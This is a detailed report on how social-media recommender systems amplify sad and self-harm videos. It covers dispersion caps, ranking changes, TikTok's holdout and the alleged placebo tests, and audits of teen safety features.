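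Detectors that use health records face the same problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies of them. The algorithms were typically 6.5 to 9.9 times as likely to flag someone who later self-harmed or died by suicide as someone who did not. The imaginary detector above has a ratio of 8, so it is about as good. For a ratio of 10, the review calculated how many flags would be right over a year:

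- 0.1% for suicide in the general population
- 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm
- 66% for further self-harm among people discharged after self-harm

The reviewers concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment first. A platform's users are much more like the general population than like hospital patients, so the more serious the outcome the platform tried to predict, the smaller the share of its flags that would be correct.

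### Mistakes about videos and mistakes about people

Awareness and recovery videos are easy to mislabel because they mention the same things as harmful ones. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* examined 210 videos about depression and found that 62% portrayed depressed mood, 29% hopelessness and 16% suicidal thoughts. A psychologist listing warning signs and a person expressing despair could both fit these categories, so seeking help can make a viewer's history look worse. In Jacobucci and colleagues' study, the screens the model rated as riskiest included coping advice, requests for support and platforms' own safety messages.

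Coded language, or "algospeak", causes the opposite mistake, because filters miss misspellings and euphemisms. In *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, Haime and Biddle (2025) searched Instagram, TikTok, Tumblr and Tellmi, a smaller mental-health app. The first three blocked plain searches for suicide and self-harm and offered support instead. But at least one coded term worked on each platform, and on the first three these terms led to more graphic material and further codes. On Tellmi, where people check every post, the results were not harmful.

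A longer list of banned words would help only until users changed the codes. Some codes might be ordinary words, and blocking those would catch harmless videos. Labelling the images and speech as well could find material that the captions hide.

Even if every video were labelled correctly, a watch history would not show why someone was watching. A mother may be trying to understand her son's self-harm, a therapist may want to know what patients are seeing, and someone who has lost a friend may watch memorial videos every night. The bereaved person may need support, but that does not mean they are suicidal. Comparing people's viewing with their own past viewing could help avoid flagging the therapist, whose viewing may be steady for years. It would not help much with the mother or the bereaved person, because their viewing probably changed suddenly.

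Other people at risk may watch only football and comedy. Their watch histories would give little reason to flag them, and a platform that assumed unflagged viewers were safe could overlook them.

### Counting videos without judging the viewer

A platform could count how many of a viewer's last 40 videos were about depression or self-harm, and space such videos out once the count passed a chosen limit. It would not have to estimate whether the viewer was depressed, because the same rule would apply to the mother, the therapist and the person in low mood.

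Counting flagged videos can also work with a mediocre labeller, because the errors partly average out. The labeller in the UCLA audit wrongly flagged, by a rough estimate, 11% of unrelated videos. If the limit were 10 flagged videos out of 40 and the errors were independent, a feed with no mental-health videos would reach the limit in only about 1% of 40-video sessions. The labeller flagged 45% of videos for the most engaged test accounts, and a feed like theirs would reach the limit more than 99% of the time. Real errors would cluster more. Someone who likes sad films, for instance, might get many false labels in one evening.

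Kelly and colleagues suggest a version that leaves the decision to the viewer. A phone could alert people when negative content builds up during the day, especially if that content is also calm, and let them see the pattern. The alert would describe only what had been on the screen, not the person's health.

Like a filter, the count could hold back helpful recovery stories. It would also apply the same limit to everyone, and a limit that suits most people may be too high for someone in crisis. A stored count could still reveal something private, though less directly than a label such as "probably depressed", which also poses a legal problem. The platform could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the count after each session, but it would then miss a slow build-up over several weeks.

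## What can a platform change in the feed?

A platform can remove a video, leave it up without recommending it, rank it lower, space similar videos apart, or change what its system infers when someone lingers on a video. Keeping a video out of the feed makes sense if it promotes self-harm. Ordinary sad videos are mostly a problem when someone sees many of them, so spacing them out works better. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram have all announced some form of spacing, but their announcements don't give the limit.

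### Keeping a video out

When a platform removes a video, no one can watch it, even people who search for it or follow its creator. Platforms mostly remove videos that break their rules.

A platform can also leave a video up for followers to find but make it ineligible for recommendation. TikTok says in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that its safety team reviews videos as they gain popularity, to keep unsuitable ones out of recommendations. This focuses reviewers' time on the videos that reach the most people. But a feed on one theme can consist of many small videos, none popular enough to receive this additional review.

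Instagram lets people post about their own struggles with suicide or self-harm, but aims not to recommend those posts. In *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), Meta said it would also hide such posts from under-18s in the main feed and Stories, even when someone they follow had shared them.

Meta's own example is a person describing an ongoing struggle with thoughts of self-harm. The company calls this an important story that can reduce stigma, but says it isn't necessarily suitable for all young people. One drawback of hiding such posts is that if a 16-year-old writes about struggling, classmates who might have replied may never see it. Meta says it sends the person who posted links to expert organisations, which is useful but doesn't replace a message from a friend.

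These measures assess each video separately, so they treat a breakup video the same way whether it is the first or the eighteenth the viewer has seen that day.

### Lowering a video's score

A platform can also lower a video's ranking score, for example by multiplying it by 0.7. The video then appears in the feed only if it still outscores the alternatives.

A fixed penalty on sad videos has the least effect on the people most drawn to them. Suppose the best alternative video scores 45 for each of two viewers. A sad video scores 50 for the one who watches such videos occasionally and 90 for the one who lingers on them every night. A 30% penalty lowers these scores to 35 and 63. The sad video now ranks below the alternative for the occasional viewer, but it still ranks first for the nightly viewer.

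The penalty would have to exceed 50% to change what the nightly viewer sees, and at that level everyone else would almost never see the video. The penalty would work better if it grew with the number of sad videos a person had just watched, and dispersion does something close to this.

Meta's content controls make sensitive posts harder to come across in places such as Search and Explore, and in January 2024 the company began moving all teenagers to the strictest setting. Meta doesn't say whether the setting lowers a post's score or excludes the post.

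### Spacing videos out

Dispersion targets what TikTok describes as content that is fine as a single video but "problematic if viewed in clusters". A simple version works like this:

1. Label each candidate video as on the theme or not.
2. Take the highest-ranked video that the viewer has not seen.
3. If it is on the theme, count the theme's videos among the last nine shown.
4. If that count has reached the cap, which here is one, keep the video for later and try the next-ranked one. Otherwise, show it.
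5. Move the window along by one video and go back to step 2.

Someone who watches 40 videos a day, as each account in the UCLA audit did, would see 18 on the theme at the 45% saturation that the most engaged accounts reached. If the platform capped the theme at one in any ten videos, that viewer would see 4, for example the 1st, 11th, 21st and 31st.

The system has to go further down its list to fill the other 36 places. If 45% of the list is on the theme throughout, it needs about 65 candidates instead of 40. The later candidates have slightly lower predicted appeal to the viewer, so the cap probably reduces watch time by some amount.

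The cap also slows the feedback loop, because the system learns only from what it shows. In the toy feed, where a viewer watches sad videos for 20 seconds and others for 10, the sad share passes 60% after five rounds without a cap. With a cap of 10%, the viewer spends about 18% of the time on sad videos, so the system would raise their share to 18% in the next round, but the cap holds it at 10% each time. If the platform lifts the cap, the share rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47% over the next three rounds.

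But the cap lets through the four videos with the highest scores, rather than the four gentlest. These tend to be the videos the system predicts will hold the viewer longest.

### Why the details matter

Two companies could both say they space out sad videos and still have very different feeds. The table shows several rules applied to the same viewer.

| Rule | Theme videos among 40 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 18 |
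| Never two in a row | up to 18 |
| One in any ten | 4 |
| One in any ten, but the count restarts at each visit (ten visits of four videos) | up to 10 |
| One in any ten for sadness, loneliness and breakups, each counted separately | up to 12 |
| One in any ten, with a labeller that misses a third of the theme's videos | about 12 |

A rule against showing two sad videos in a row may only change the order of the feed, since a feed of 40 videos can include 18 sad ones without any two being next to each other. TikTok already has this kind of rule for videos by the same creator or with the same sound.

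In the last row, 45 of every 100 videos in the system's list are on the theme, but the labeller finds only 30 of them. The other 15 go unlabelled, as do the 55 ordinary videos. The cap still lets in four labelled videos, and the remaining 36 places go to unlabelled ones. About eight of those 36 are on the theme, because 15 in every 70 unlabelled videos are. Missing a third of the videos on the theme therefore triples the number the viewer sees, from 4 to about 12.

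A cap on depressive or self-harm videos doesn't apply to the ones the platform fails to detect. If a viewer lingers on those, the system can recommend more like them, so the problem could get worse over time. The errors are also unlikely to be random, and a person whose feed is full of coded language would get the least protection.

False alarms do much less damage in dispersion than in removal, because a wrongly labelled video usually just appears later instead of disappearing for everyone. A platform can therefore set the labeller for dispersion to flag borderline videos. At the UCLA labeller's estimated rate of false alarms, an ordinary feed would have about four false labels in 40 videos. A cap of one labelled video in ten would delay some of these and leave the rest of the feed alone.

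### Giving less weight to watch time

Dispersion limits what the system shows but doesn't change its estimate of the viewer's interests. A platform could instead stop treating long watch times on sensitive themes as strong evidence of interest.

A modest discount on the extra watch time may not achieve much. Suppose the system in the toy feed counts only half of the extra ten seconds the viewer spends on each sad video, treating it as a 15-second watch instead of a 20-second one. Sad videos then pass half of the feed after eight rounds instead of five. Their share stops growing only if the system ignores the extra time completely.

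Ignoring watch time entirely would discard useful information, because most people reject a video by quickly swiping past it. A better rule might treat skipping a sad video as a reason to show fewer on that theme, without treating lingering as a reason to show more. Someone who wants more could still press "like" or follow the creator. But people press "like" on few of the videos they watch, so some who find these videos comforting would probably get fewer of them.

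### Forgetting old signals faster

Faster forgetting would help people who have recovered but still get videos suited to how they felt months ago. One way to do it is to give each past view a weight that halves after a fixed time:

weight = 0.5^(days since the view ÷ half-life in days)

A sad video watched a month ago has half its original weight if the half-life is 30 days, and about 5% if it is seven days.

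The drawback of a shorter half-life is that recent behaviour matters more. For someone who watches the same amount every day, the latest day makes up 2.3% of the total weight with a 30-day half-life and 9.4% with a seven-day one, so one bad evening would influence the feed about four times as much. Shortening the half-life for all viewing would help after a low period, but could make the feed react more strongly at the start of one.

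A platform could avoid most of this by shortening the half-life only for sensitive themes. Activity from a sad evening would start with the same weight as now but fade sooner, while a long-standing interest in football or cooking would stay.

### Correcting the loop with causal adjustment

A recommender system gets feedback only on the items it shows people, so the effects of its own recommendations can look like people's tastes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates this with two film fans. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. It then recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and ends up treating the two as if they had the same taste.

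Recommending items at random would prevent this, but the recommendations would be poor. The paper's alternative is to estimate how a person would respond to an item if the system had shown it for reasons unrelated to that person's history. In the simplest version, each response gets a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ probability that the system would recommend this item to this person

A response to a video that had a 50% chance of appearing gets a weight of 2, and a response to one that had a 5% chance gets a weight of 20. This way, responses to the videos the system shows most often no longer dominate.

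This formula fails if an item has no chance of appearing, because the weight would be infinite. That happens often, since many systems never recommend the same item twice. In these cases, Krauth and colleagues use the person's response to that item from another time, when it could have appeared. Their full method, called causal adjustment for feedback loops, combines this substitution with the weighting formula.

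In the toy feed, this kind of weighting would stop the compounding. Suppose that 5% of the available videos are sad. After one round, they make up 9.5% of the feed, almost twice their share of the catalogue, so the weighting roughly halves the influence of each one. The only remaining boost comes from this viewer watching sad videos twice as long as others, so they stay at 9.5% of the feed instead of passing 60%.

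The adjustment can therefore stop the system from treating repetition as a preference, but it doesn't address whether the viewer's actual preferences are good for them. If someone in a low mood lingers on nearly every sad video, an accurate system will learn that pattern.

The method for items that appear only once also assumes that a person would respond to a given item the same way at any time. This assumption fits poorly when someone goes through a breakup, for example. Krauth and colleagues outline an extension for changing tastes but give no results for it.

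All the results come from simulations. In two simulated environments, one of them built from real film ratings, the system predicted ratings and ranked items more accurately with the adjustment than without it. A system that learned from randomly chosen items did better than the adjusted one in most cases. In a separate comparison with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the average squared prediction error with the adjustment was 9% lower than with no correction and 4% lower than with the best earlier method.

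The causal adjustment made different users' recommendations less alike in the environment built from film ratings, but more alike in the other one. Learning from random items also made them more alike there, so the researchers suggest that feedback isn't always the cause of sameness. This measure compares recommendations between users and doesn't show how varied one person's feed is. A platform that wanted to use causal adjustment against filter bubbles would have to test whether it reduces them.

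### Ranking by what people say they value

A platform can also survey a small sample of viewers, for instance about whether a video was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. It then adds the predicted answers to the ranking score or uses them there in place of watch time.

Suppose the system predicts that a viewer will watch a sad video for 20 seconds and a cooking video for 10, with a 40% chance of calling the sad one worthwhile and a 70% chance for the cooking one. Ranking by watch time puts the sad video first, but ranking by the chance that the viewer will call a video worthwhile puts the cooking video first. For another viewer, who finds such videos consoling, that chance might be 80% for the sad video, which would then stay on top. A cap would treat both viewers alike.

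In the closest trial, Google's engineers measured a small rise in enjoyment on YouTube Shorts. The result is encouraging for the general method, but it doesn't show whether people in low mood saw fewer sad videos or felt better afterwards.

Much would depend on what the survey asks and when. Someone might call a bleak video worthwhile straight after watching it, but say the next morning that they wished they had gone to bed instead. People who feel very low may also be less likely to answer surveys, in which case the model would have to predict their answers from those of more cheerful viewers.

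### Responding to a search for help

In the UCLA audit, accounts that had searched for help received a less harmful mix of videos than those that had searched using words of distress. This may have been a side effect of matching topics, but a platform could do it deliberately. For example, for a week after such a search, it could limit videos on the theme to those about coping or recovery. With the cap of one in ten, the viewer would get about four of these a day.

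Software can't separate supportive from harmful videos well enough to choose the supportive ones without human review. But people could check a library of 1,000 videos by hand, and at four a day it would last one viewer more than eight months. If the person searching was a worried parent or a student writing an essay, showing them these videos by mistake would do them very little harm.

Companies have announced changes to search itself. In January 2024, Meta said that Instagram would hide results for more terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, for users of all ages, and direct people to expert help. In November 2023, YouTube expanded its crisis panels to a full page for viewers of all ages, wherever the panels are available. The page shows helplines and suggests other searches, such as "self-compassion" or "grounding exercises". These suggestions seem better than an empty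 results page, because they give the person something to watch next. Neither company mentions changing the feed after such a search.

Prompts like these also reach only people who search, and in the large English school survey, few of the students who had seen self-harm content had searched for it. A platform could show the same help after several videos on the theme, using the count it already keeps for dispersion.

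Break reminders appear while people are watching, but their timing doesn't depend on what the person is watching. YouTube turns them on by default for under-18s and shows one every 60 minutes. It also has a bedtime reminder that covers 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Someone who watched like the engaged accounts in the UCLA audit, spending 32 seconds on each mental-health video and 7 on every other video, would see almost 90 mental-health videos before the first break reminder.

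### What companies have announced

The main announcements about hiding or spacing out videos and posts differ in whom they protect and from what.

| Date | Company | Users covered | Themes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | TikTok | No age group given | Sadness, breakups, extreme dieting or fitness | Test of ways to avoid a series of similar videos |
| November 2023 | YouTube | Teenagers in the United States, later elsewhere | Idealised bodies, weights or fitness levels; intimidation and non-contact fights | Limits on repeated recommendations |
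| January 2024 | Meta | Under-18s on Instagram and Facebook | Self-harm, including personal struggles | Hiding posts, even from accounts they follow |
| June 2026 | Meta | Teenagers on Instagram | Nutrition, weightlifting, coping with anxiety | Test of limits on seeing too many posts at once |

TikTok's announcement comes closest to addressing low mood. It mentions sadness and breakups, and says the company was also working to recognise when a feed consisted mostly of permitted content on themes such as loneliness. But TikTok doesn't specify how many such videos a user could see in a given period, or explain how it would decide that a video was sad. According to Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, the company also didn't mention that it would withhold the feature from millions of users as a control group.

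YouTube's limits don't cover sadness, depression or self-harm, and the company's reasoning helps to explain why. Its advisers had told it that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after repeated messages about ideal standards. That applies to videos about perfect bodies, but not obviously to videos about loneliness. YouTube extended the limits to Europe in 2024. In a later post, apparently from 2025, it describes spacing out such videos for teenagers worldwide and adds bad financial advice, delinquency and cruelty to the list, but not low mood. YouTube doesn't specify in any of these posts how many videos count as repetition. When it announced the first limits, the industry news site Social Media Today called the definitions "pretty broad" and wondered how the company would apply them.

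Meta's 2024 measure covers self-harm, but Meta didn't explain in its announcement how the software distinguishes a current struggle from a story of recovery, or how often it gets this wrong. Because the measure hides a post completely, mistakes matter more than they would with a cap.

The newer test, in Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), is a form of dispersion. It covers the main feed, Reels and the Explore page. Engadget's *Instagram tests new limits* describes its target as posts that break no rules but may affect teenagers badly if they see many of them. Meta says such posts can be helpful but that teenagers should see them alongside other content. It doesn't give the limit, the countries or the number of teenagers in the test. The examples don't include sadness or loneliness, and one of them, "how to cope with anxiety", sounds more like support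 than harm. Whether the test mainly reduces distressing posts or useful advice will depend on the details.

A more drastic change is to switch recommendations off. As part of a legal settlement, Instagram will let teenagers in the United States do this from December 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. They will be able to choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Lingering on a sad video can't change this feed, but a teenager who already follows accounts about self-hatred will still see everything those accounts post, unless another safeguard hides it.

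## Have platforms' safeguards worked?

Nobody outside the companies knows how well spacing out sad videos works. TikTok ran a test large enough to find out, leaving about 15 million Americans on the old feed, but it hasn't published how they compared with users on the new one. Outside researchers have tested other protections for teenagers, and more than half failed in the largest recent test.

### TikTok's holdout

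In 2021, TikTok changed its recommender system to break up runs of videos on themes such as sadness and loneliness. It kept 10% of its US users on the old version as a holdout group for comparison. TikTok calls this kind of test a "backtest".

The test became public on 4 August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek described a confidential TikTok review from March 2023 that was under a court seal. Fortune carried a follow-up by the same Bloomberg reporter, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). It quotes TikTok's staff, who explained the design as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

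The review concerned the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok had randomly selected it for the holdout group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. In a letter to TikTok, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal summarise Bloomberg's reporting (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. They also wrote that the measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

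The reviewers recommended shrinking the holdout group to under 1% of users and running tests for seven days instead of up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, which summarises the Bloomberg article. They noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million people without the update.

That would still be a very large reduction. If all 15 million people stayed in the original group for a full year, they spent 780 million user-weeks on the old feed. A one-week test of 1.8 million people is less than 1/400 of that.

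TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine and that the company has since refined its testing. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that "our hearts break for any family that experienced a tragic loss" and that TikTok invests heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules.

### What one account can tell us

One case cannot show that the safeguard would have changed the outcome, because nobody can observe what Nasca would have watched on the new feed or how he would have felt. Suicide usually has several causes, and a watch history records very little of a person's life.

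The review is better evidence about the feed. It shows that TikTok's old system could give a teenager a feed of mostly sad videos, on a real account and over thousands of videos. The viewing was unusually heavy, at about 540 videos a day. The typical user watches about 90, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025).

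Moderation also failed in that feed. Nearly 10% of the videos, or up to 54 a day, broke the rules and should not have appeared in either version. The holdout does not explain their presence, because dispersion is meant for videos that the rules allow.

A cap might also have left many sad videos in such a feed. TikTok hasn't disclosed its limit, but a cap of one in ten would still allow 54 sad videos a day for someone who watches 540. A limit on the share of the feed allows more sad videos the more someone watches, so a daily maximum might be a useful addition.

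Comparing the groups would be far more informative than any single account. TikTok could report how many users in each group had feeds in which more than half the content was sad, how long this lasted, and how the results differed by age. The senators asked for the complete results by 1 September 2026.

Until TikTok publishes them, the best outside indication comes from the UCLA audit of January 2026, four years after the test began. Mental-health videos still made up roughly 40% to 45% of the videos shown to the most engaged accounts. If TikTok's spacing applied to those accounts, it must have classed many of these videos as harmless, failed to detect them, or allowed them to make up that much of the feed. The share might have been even higher without the spacing.

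Anyone in the United States who is struggling can call or text 988, and Befrienders Worldwide lists helplines in other countries.

### The case for holdouts

Without a holdout, a company can easily mistake a coincidence for success. Suppose the share of users with mostly sad feeds falls from 2% to 1% in the three months after a safeguard launches in January. The safeguard may have worked, or people may watch fewer sad videos in spring. A holdout group goes through the same months without the safeguard, so any difference between the groups is probably due to the safeguard.

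Safeguards can also backfire, for example by holding back more recovery stories than harmful videos, and nobody would know without a comparison.

In TikTok's own tests, a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day barely reduced their time on the app. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. A project manager had written that the goal was to improve public trust through media coverage, not to reduce time spent. TikTok objected to the disclosure of these documents. In OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), a spokesman says that the legal complaint containing them "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

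People in a holdout also keep the feed that everyone had before, so the company has not made anything worse for them. TikTok makes a similar argument about its tests in general. It confirmed in a court filing that some users may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

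This is a reasonable defence when a company doesn't know whether a change will help. It gets weaker as the evidence for the change improves, because people still on the old version lack a protection that the company has good reason to think they need.

*A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, from the commentary site Pixel Envy, suggests that TikTok already had reason to expect the change to be an improvement, because it gave the change to 90% of users, whereas Google first tries new features on a small group. That seems plausible. If TikTok had followed Google's approach and started with 10%, nine times as many people would have stayed on the old feed, so the unusual split counts in TikTok's favour, at least at the start of the test.

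### The case against this one

A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but had not known about the test, made two main criticisms of it to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web, he thought that the held-back group was too large, and that TikTok should have excluded under-18s from the group and material such as videos about suicide from the test. TikTok did not directly respond to either point.

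A rough calculation can check the criticism of the holdout's size. Suppose 1% of users would have a mostly sad feed under the old system, and the safeguard halves that share. A test with about 4,700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TikTok's holdout was about 3,200 times as large.

A group of 15 million is more useful for detecting tiny changes in how much people use the app. If half of all users open TikTok on a given day, comparing 15 million people with the other 135 million could detect a difference of about 0.04 percentage points from that day's data alone. This fits the stated aim of measuring daily active users, although 10% may just have been TikTok's usual group size.

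A company can reasonably measure how much a safeguard reduces use. If the reduction is small, other companies have less excuse for not adopting the safeguard. But the company should decide whether to keep it mainly by whether it protects people, and the published quotations mention only measures of use. Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have considered reversing the change if those measures had fallen. The senators also asked TikTok whether it had ever dropped or altered a safety feature because it reduced use.

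The test's length is also hard to justify. Engaged feeds in the UCLA audit levelled off within a week, so a seven-day test could capture much of the effect on what new accounts see. It would be less useful for measuring mood, which may take weeks to change, but there is no public sign that TikTok was measuring it.

Leaving out minors would have had a real drawback, since TikTok would not have learned whether the safeguard worked for the people who may need it most. There were safer ways to find out:

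- TikTok could have given all minors some version of the safeguard and compared a cap of one in ten with a cap of one in twenty.
- It could have moved people out of the holdout automatically once, for example, half of their last 200 videos were on a sensitive theme.
- It could have kept suicide and self-harm videos out of both feeds and tested only the spacing of milder ones.

The automatic exit would matter even in a seven-day test, because someone who watches 540 videos a day would see almost 3,800 in a week but reach the 200-video check on the first day. The exit would make the comparison slightly less reliable, since the people with the saddest feeds would leave the group early. TikTok could handle this by counting how many people in each group reached the threshold, which would also be a useful result.

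None of these options deals with consent. The people in the holdout did not know they were in a test, and few people expect a company to assign safety features at random. TikTok could have started by telling all users that it sometimes delays safety updates for a small group, though parents might reasonably refuse consent.

TikTok's test lasted up to a year and included 15 million people, some of them children. That is hard to defend, because TikTok needed far fewer people and much less time to learn whether the safeguard worked. A short test on a few thousand adults, with an automatic exit, would have been easy to justify.

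### The alleged placebo tests

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and amended the complaint in August 2026. A judge unsealed the new allegations on 7 October. They cover the holdout, in which James says TikTok gave some users an experience that was "less safe by design", and a separate set of "ghost" or placebo tests.

The placebo tests concerned tools such as "Algo Refresh", which is meant to reset a person's recommendations. Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, a Reuters report, sets out the allegations:

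- In 2023, TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who tried to use the tool a version that did nothing. They included teenagers and children.
- These people believed that they had reset their recommendations, but their feeds did not change.
- TikTok compared them with people who got the working version, to study time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue.
- A product manager had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".
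- TikTok told users that the tool would reset the recommendation system, when the change was only temporary.

No court has ruled on these claims. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. A spokesperson said that the company, like most others, regularly tests new products and features to "understand how they work in the real world".

If the allegations are accurate, the placebo tests are harder to defend than the holdout, even though they involved far fewer people. Unlike people in the holdout, who had not asked for anything, those who pressed "refresh" may have been trying to get away from videos that upset them, and TikTok would have led them to believe they had succeeded. When the same videos kept coming, they might have concluded that nothing would help, or stopped looking for another setting.

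A placebo group can be scientifically useful because it separates the effect of the new videos from the effect of believing that the feed was reset. People who believe this might enjoy their feed more or use it differently, whatever it contains. But participants in a medical trial normally know that they might receive a placebo, and they can decline.

TikTok could also have used its own records, without a placebo, to check whether the tool changed what people saw. To measure the effect on time spent, it could have delayed the reset by a week for some users and told them so. This would not have fully separated the effect of believing the feed had been reset from the effect of the new content, but it would have avoided deceiving anyone.

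### Do younger accounts get safer feeds?

Platforms say they apply stricter rules to teenagers. One way to check is to open accounts that list different ages, use them in the same way, and compare what the feeds recommend.

Xue and colleagues ran 20 TikTok accounts in Italy, half registered as 13-year-olds and half as adults just over 18. Each account scrolled through 88 videos a day for four days. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) compared accounts with user ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, and people checked 3,000 videos by hand. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), the newest and largest of these audits, used accounts with four user ages in France, Italy and Sweden and collected 36,971 videos.

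The table shows the share of videos labelled harmful when accounts only scrolled.

| Audit | Feed | Age 13 | Age 18 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues (medians) | TikTok, Italy | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Eltaher and colleagues | YouTube Shorts | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
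| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

The levels reported by different audits are not comparable. For 13-year-olds on TikTok in Italy, one audit found 2.3% and another found 27.9%. The audits took place at different times, but much of the gap probably comes from the labelling. Xue and colleagues used a language model to label each video from its written description, while Saffari and Pierri also gave their model the speech and eight still images. Even with this extra information, the model's labels agreed only moderately with those of native speakers, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

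The comparison between ages is more useful, but its results conflict. Xue and colleagues conclude that TikTok showed minors and adults much the same content, but when three Italian speakers checked a sample of 50 videos from each age group, they judged 26 of the adult videos harmful and only 15 of the youth ones. The model's rates would suggest fewer than 19 harmful videos in the whole sample, but the speakers found 41, so the model probably missed most of them and could easily have missed a difference between ages too.

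Eltaher and colleagues conclude that accounts for 13-year-olds were mostly shown more harmful content than accounts for 18-year-olds, and sooner. The difference on TikTok is small enough to be chance. It is larger on YouTube, but the researchers used the least restrictive parental setting for the younger accounts. This is realistic for children whose parents don't engage with the settings, but it doesn't test the stricter ones. By the paper's description, each result also comes from a single account, and two new accounts can be shown different videos for reasons unrelated to age.

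Saffari and Pierri help explain why the findings conflict. They separated content that TikTok restricts to adults, such as gambling or sexually suggestive videos, from content that it bans for everyone. In Sweden, adult-only content made up 8.6% of the feed for 13-year-olds and 24.5% for 40-year-olds. In Italy, the shares were 17.2% and 26.7%. Banned content was no less common in minors' feeds, and its highest share in any scrolled feed was 15.1%, for Swedish 13-year-olds.

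So the age restrictions seem to partly work, at least in those two countries. They can't help with banned videos that moderators have missed, because the system only restricts videos that have been identified. Better detection would protect teenagers from these videos more than another setting for teenagers would.

Safeguards look weaker in search. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts searched for terms linked to harmful subjects, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, and the difference between age groups largely disappeared. Some of this is unavoidable because search is meant to return what people look for, but TikTok showed no visible warning or block. The feeds then returned to roughly their previous level of harmful content, which is further reason to doubt that a single search has a lasting effect.

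These audits provide little evidence about sad videos. Their "harmful" categories ranged from violence to fraud, and sexually suggestive content was the largest category in Saffari and Pierri's data. Neither TikTok-only audit searched for self-harm terms. Eltaher and colleagues reported a mental and behavioural health category, which includes self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous challenges. When the accounts only scrolled, this category made up 5.5% of the YouTube feed at age 13 and 3.3% at age 18, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% on TikTok. The researchers rated almost all of these videos as low severity, and none of those shown to 13-year-olds as high severity.

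The accounts also didn't linger on sad videos. Those in Eltaher's study watched each English-language video for about 20 seconds, and those in Saffari and Pierri's study moved on within a second. Dispersion matters when a feed would otherwise fill with one theme, so these tests could not show whether dispersion worked. A better audit would combine accounts of different ages with the UCLA script.

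### Do the advertised features work?

For *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (Matsumoto, Béjar and colleagues, 2026), Laura Edelson of Northeastern University and colleagues tested 86 individual child safety features on four platforms instead of whole feeds. They found that only 35 both worked as the company described and were realistic for a child to use.

Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, a CNN report, gives failure rates for each platform, which correspond to these counts:

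| Platform | Tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives slightly different counts for Instagram and YouTube, but its figures add up to 50 failures instead of the reported 51.

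"Failed" covers several problems. The researchers could not trigger nine features, and they classed 34 as broken, including some that a child could easily get around. The other eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. So half of the features were missing or broken, still a poor result, but a little better than the headline figure.

The most relevant safeguards block searches for self-harm content and offer support instead, and all four platforms say they have them. After a TikTok account registered to a minor searched for self-harm and disordered eating, the app suggested more searches on the same themes. Instagram's search bar suggested misspellings that could get around its restrictions. YouTube's search restrictions passed testing, but a child could dismiss the page of support resources and continue. YouTube says that a teenager who does this will still see only videos rated as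 safe for their age.

TikTok's suggestions are more worrying than a filter that misses a misspelling, because the app supplied the coded terms and the child did not have to know them already.

Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said it misrepresents features or gives no evidence that they are broken. Some of Meta's objections are fair. The researchers counted Instagram's prompt to reconsider a bullying comment as missing because it never appeared, but Instagram says the prompt isn't designed to appear between accounts that follow each other. The researchers also never saw a warning screen for sensitive content, and Meta says their feeds may not have contained such content.

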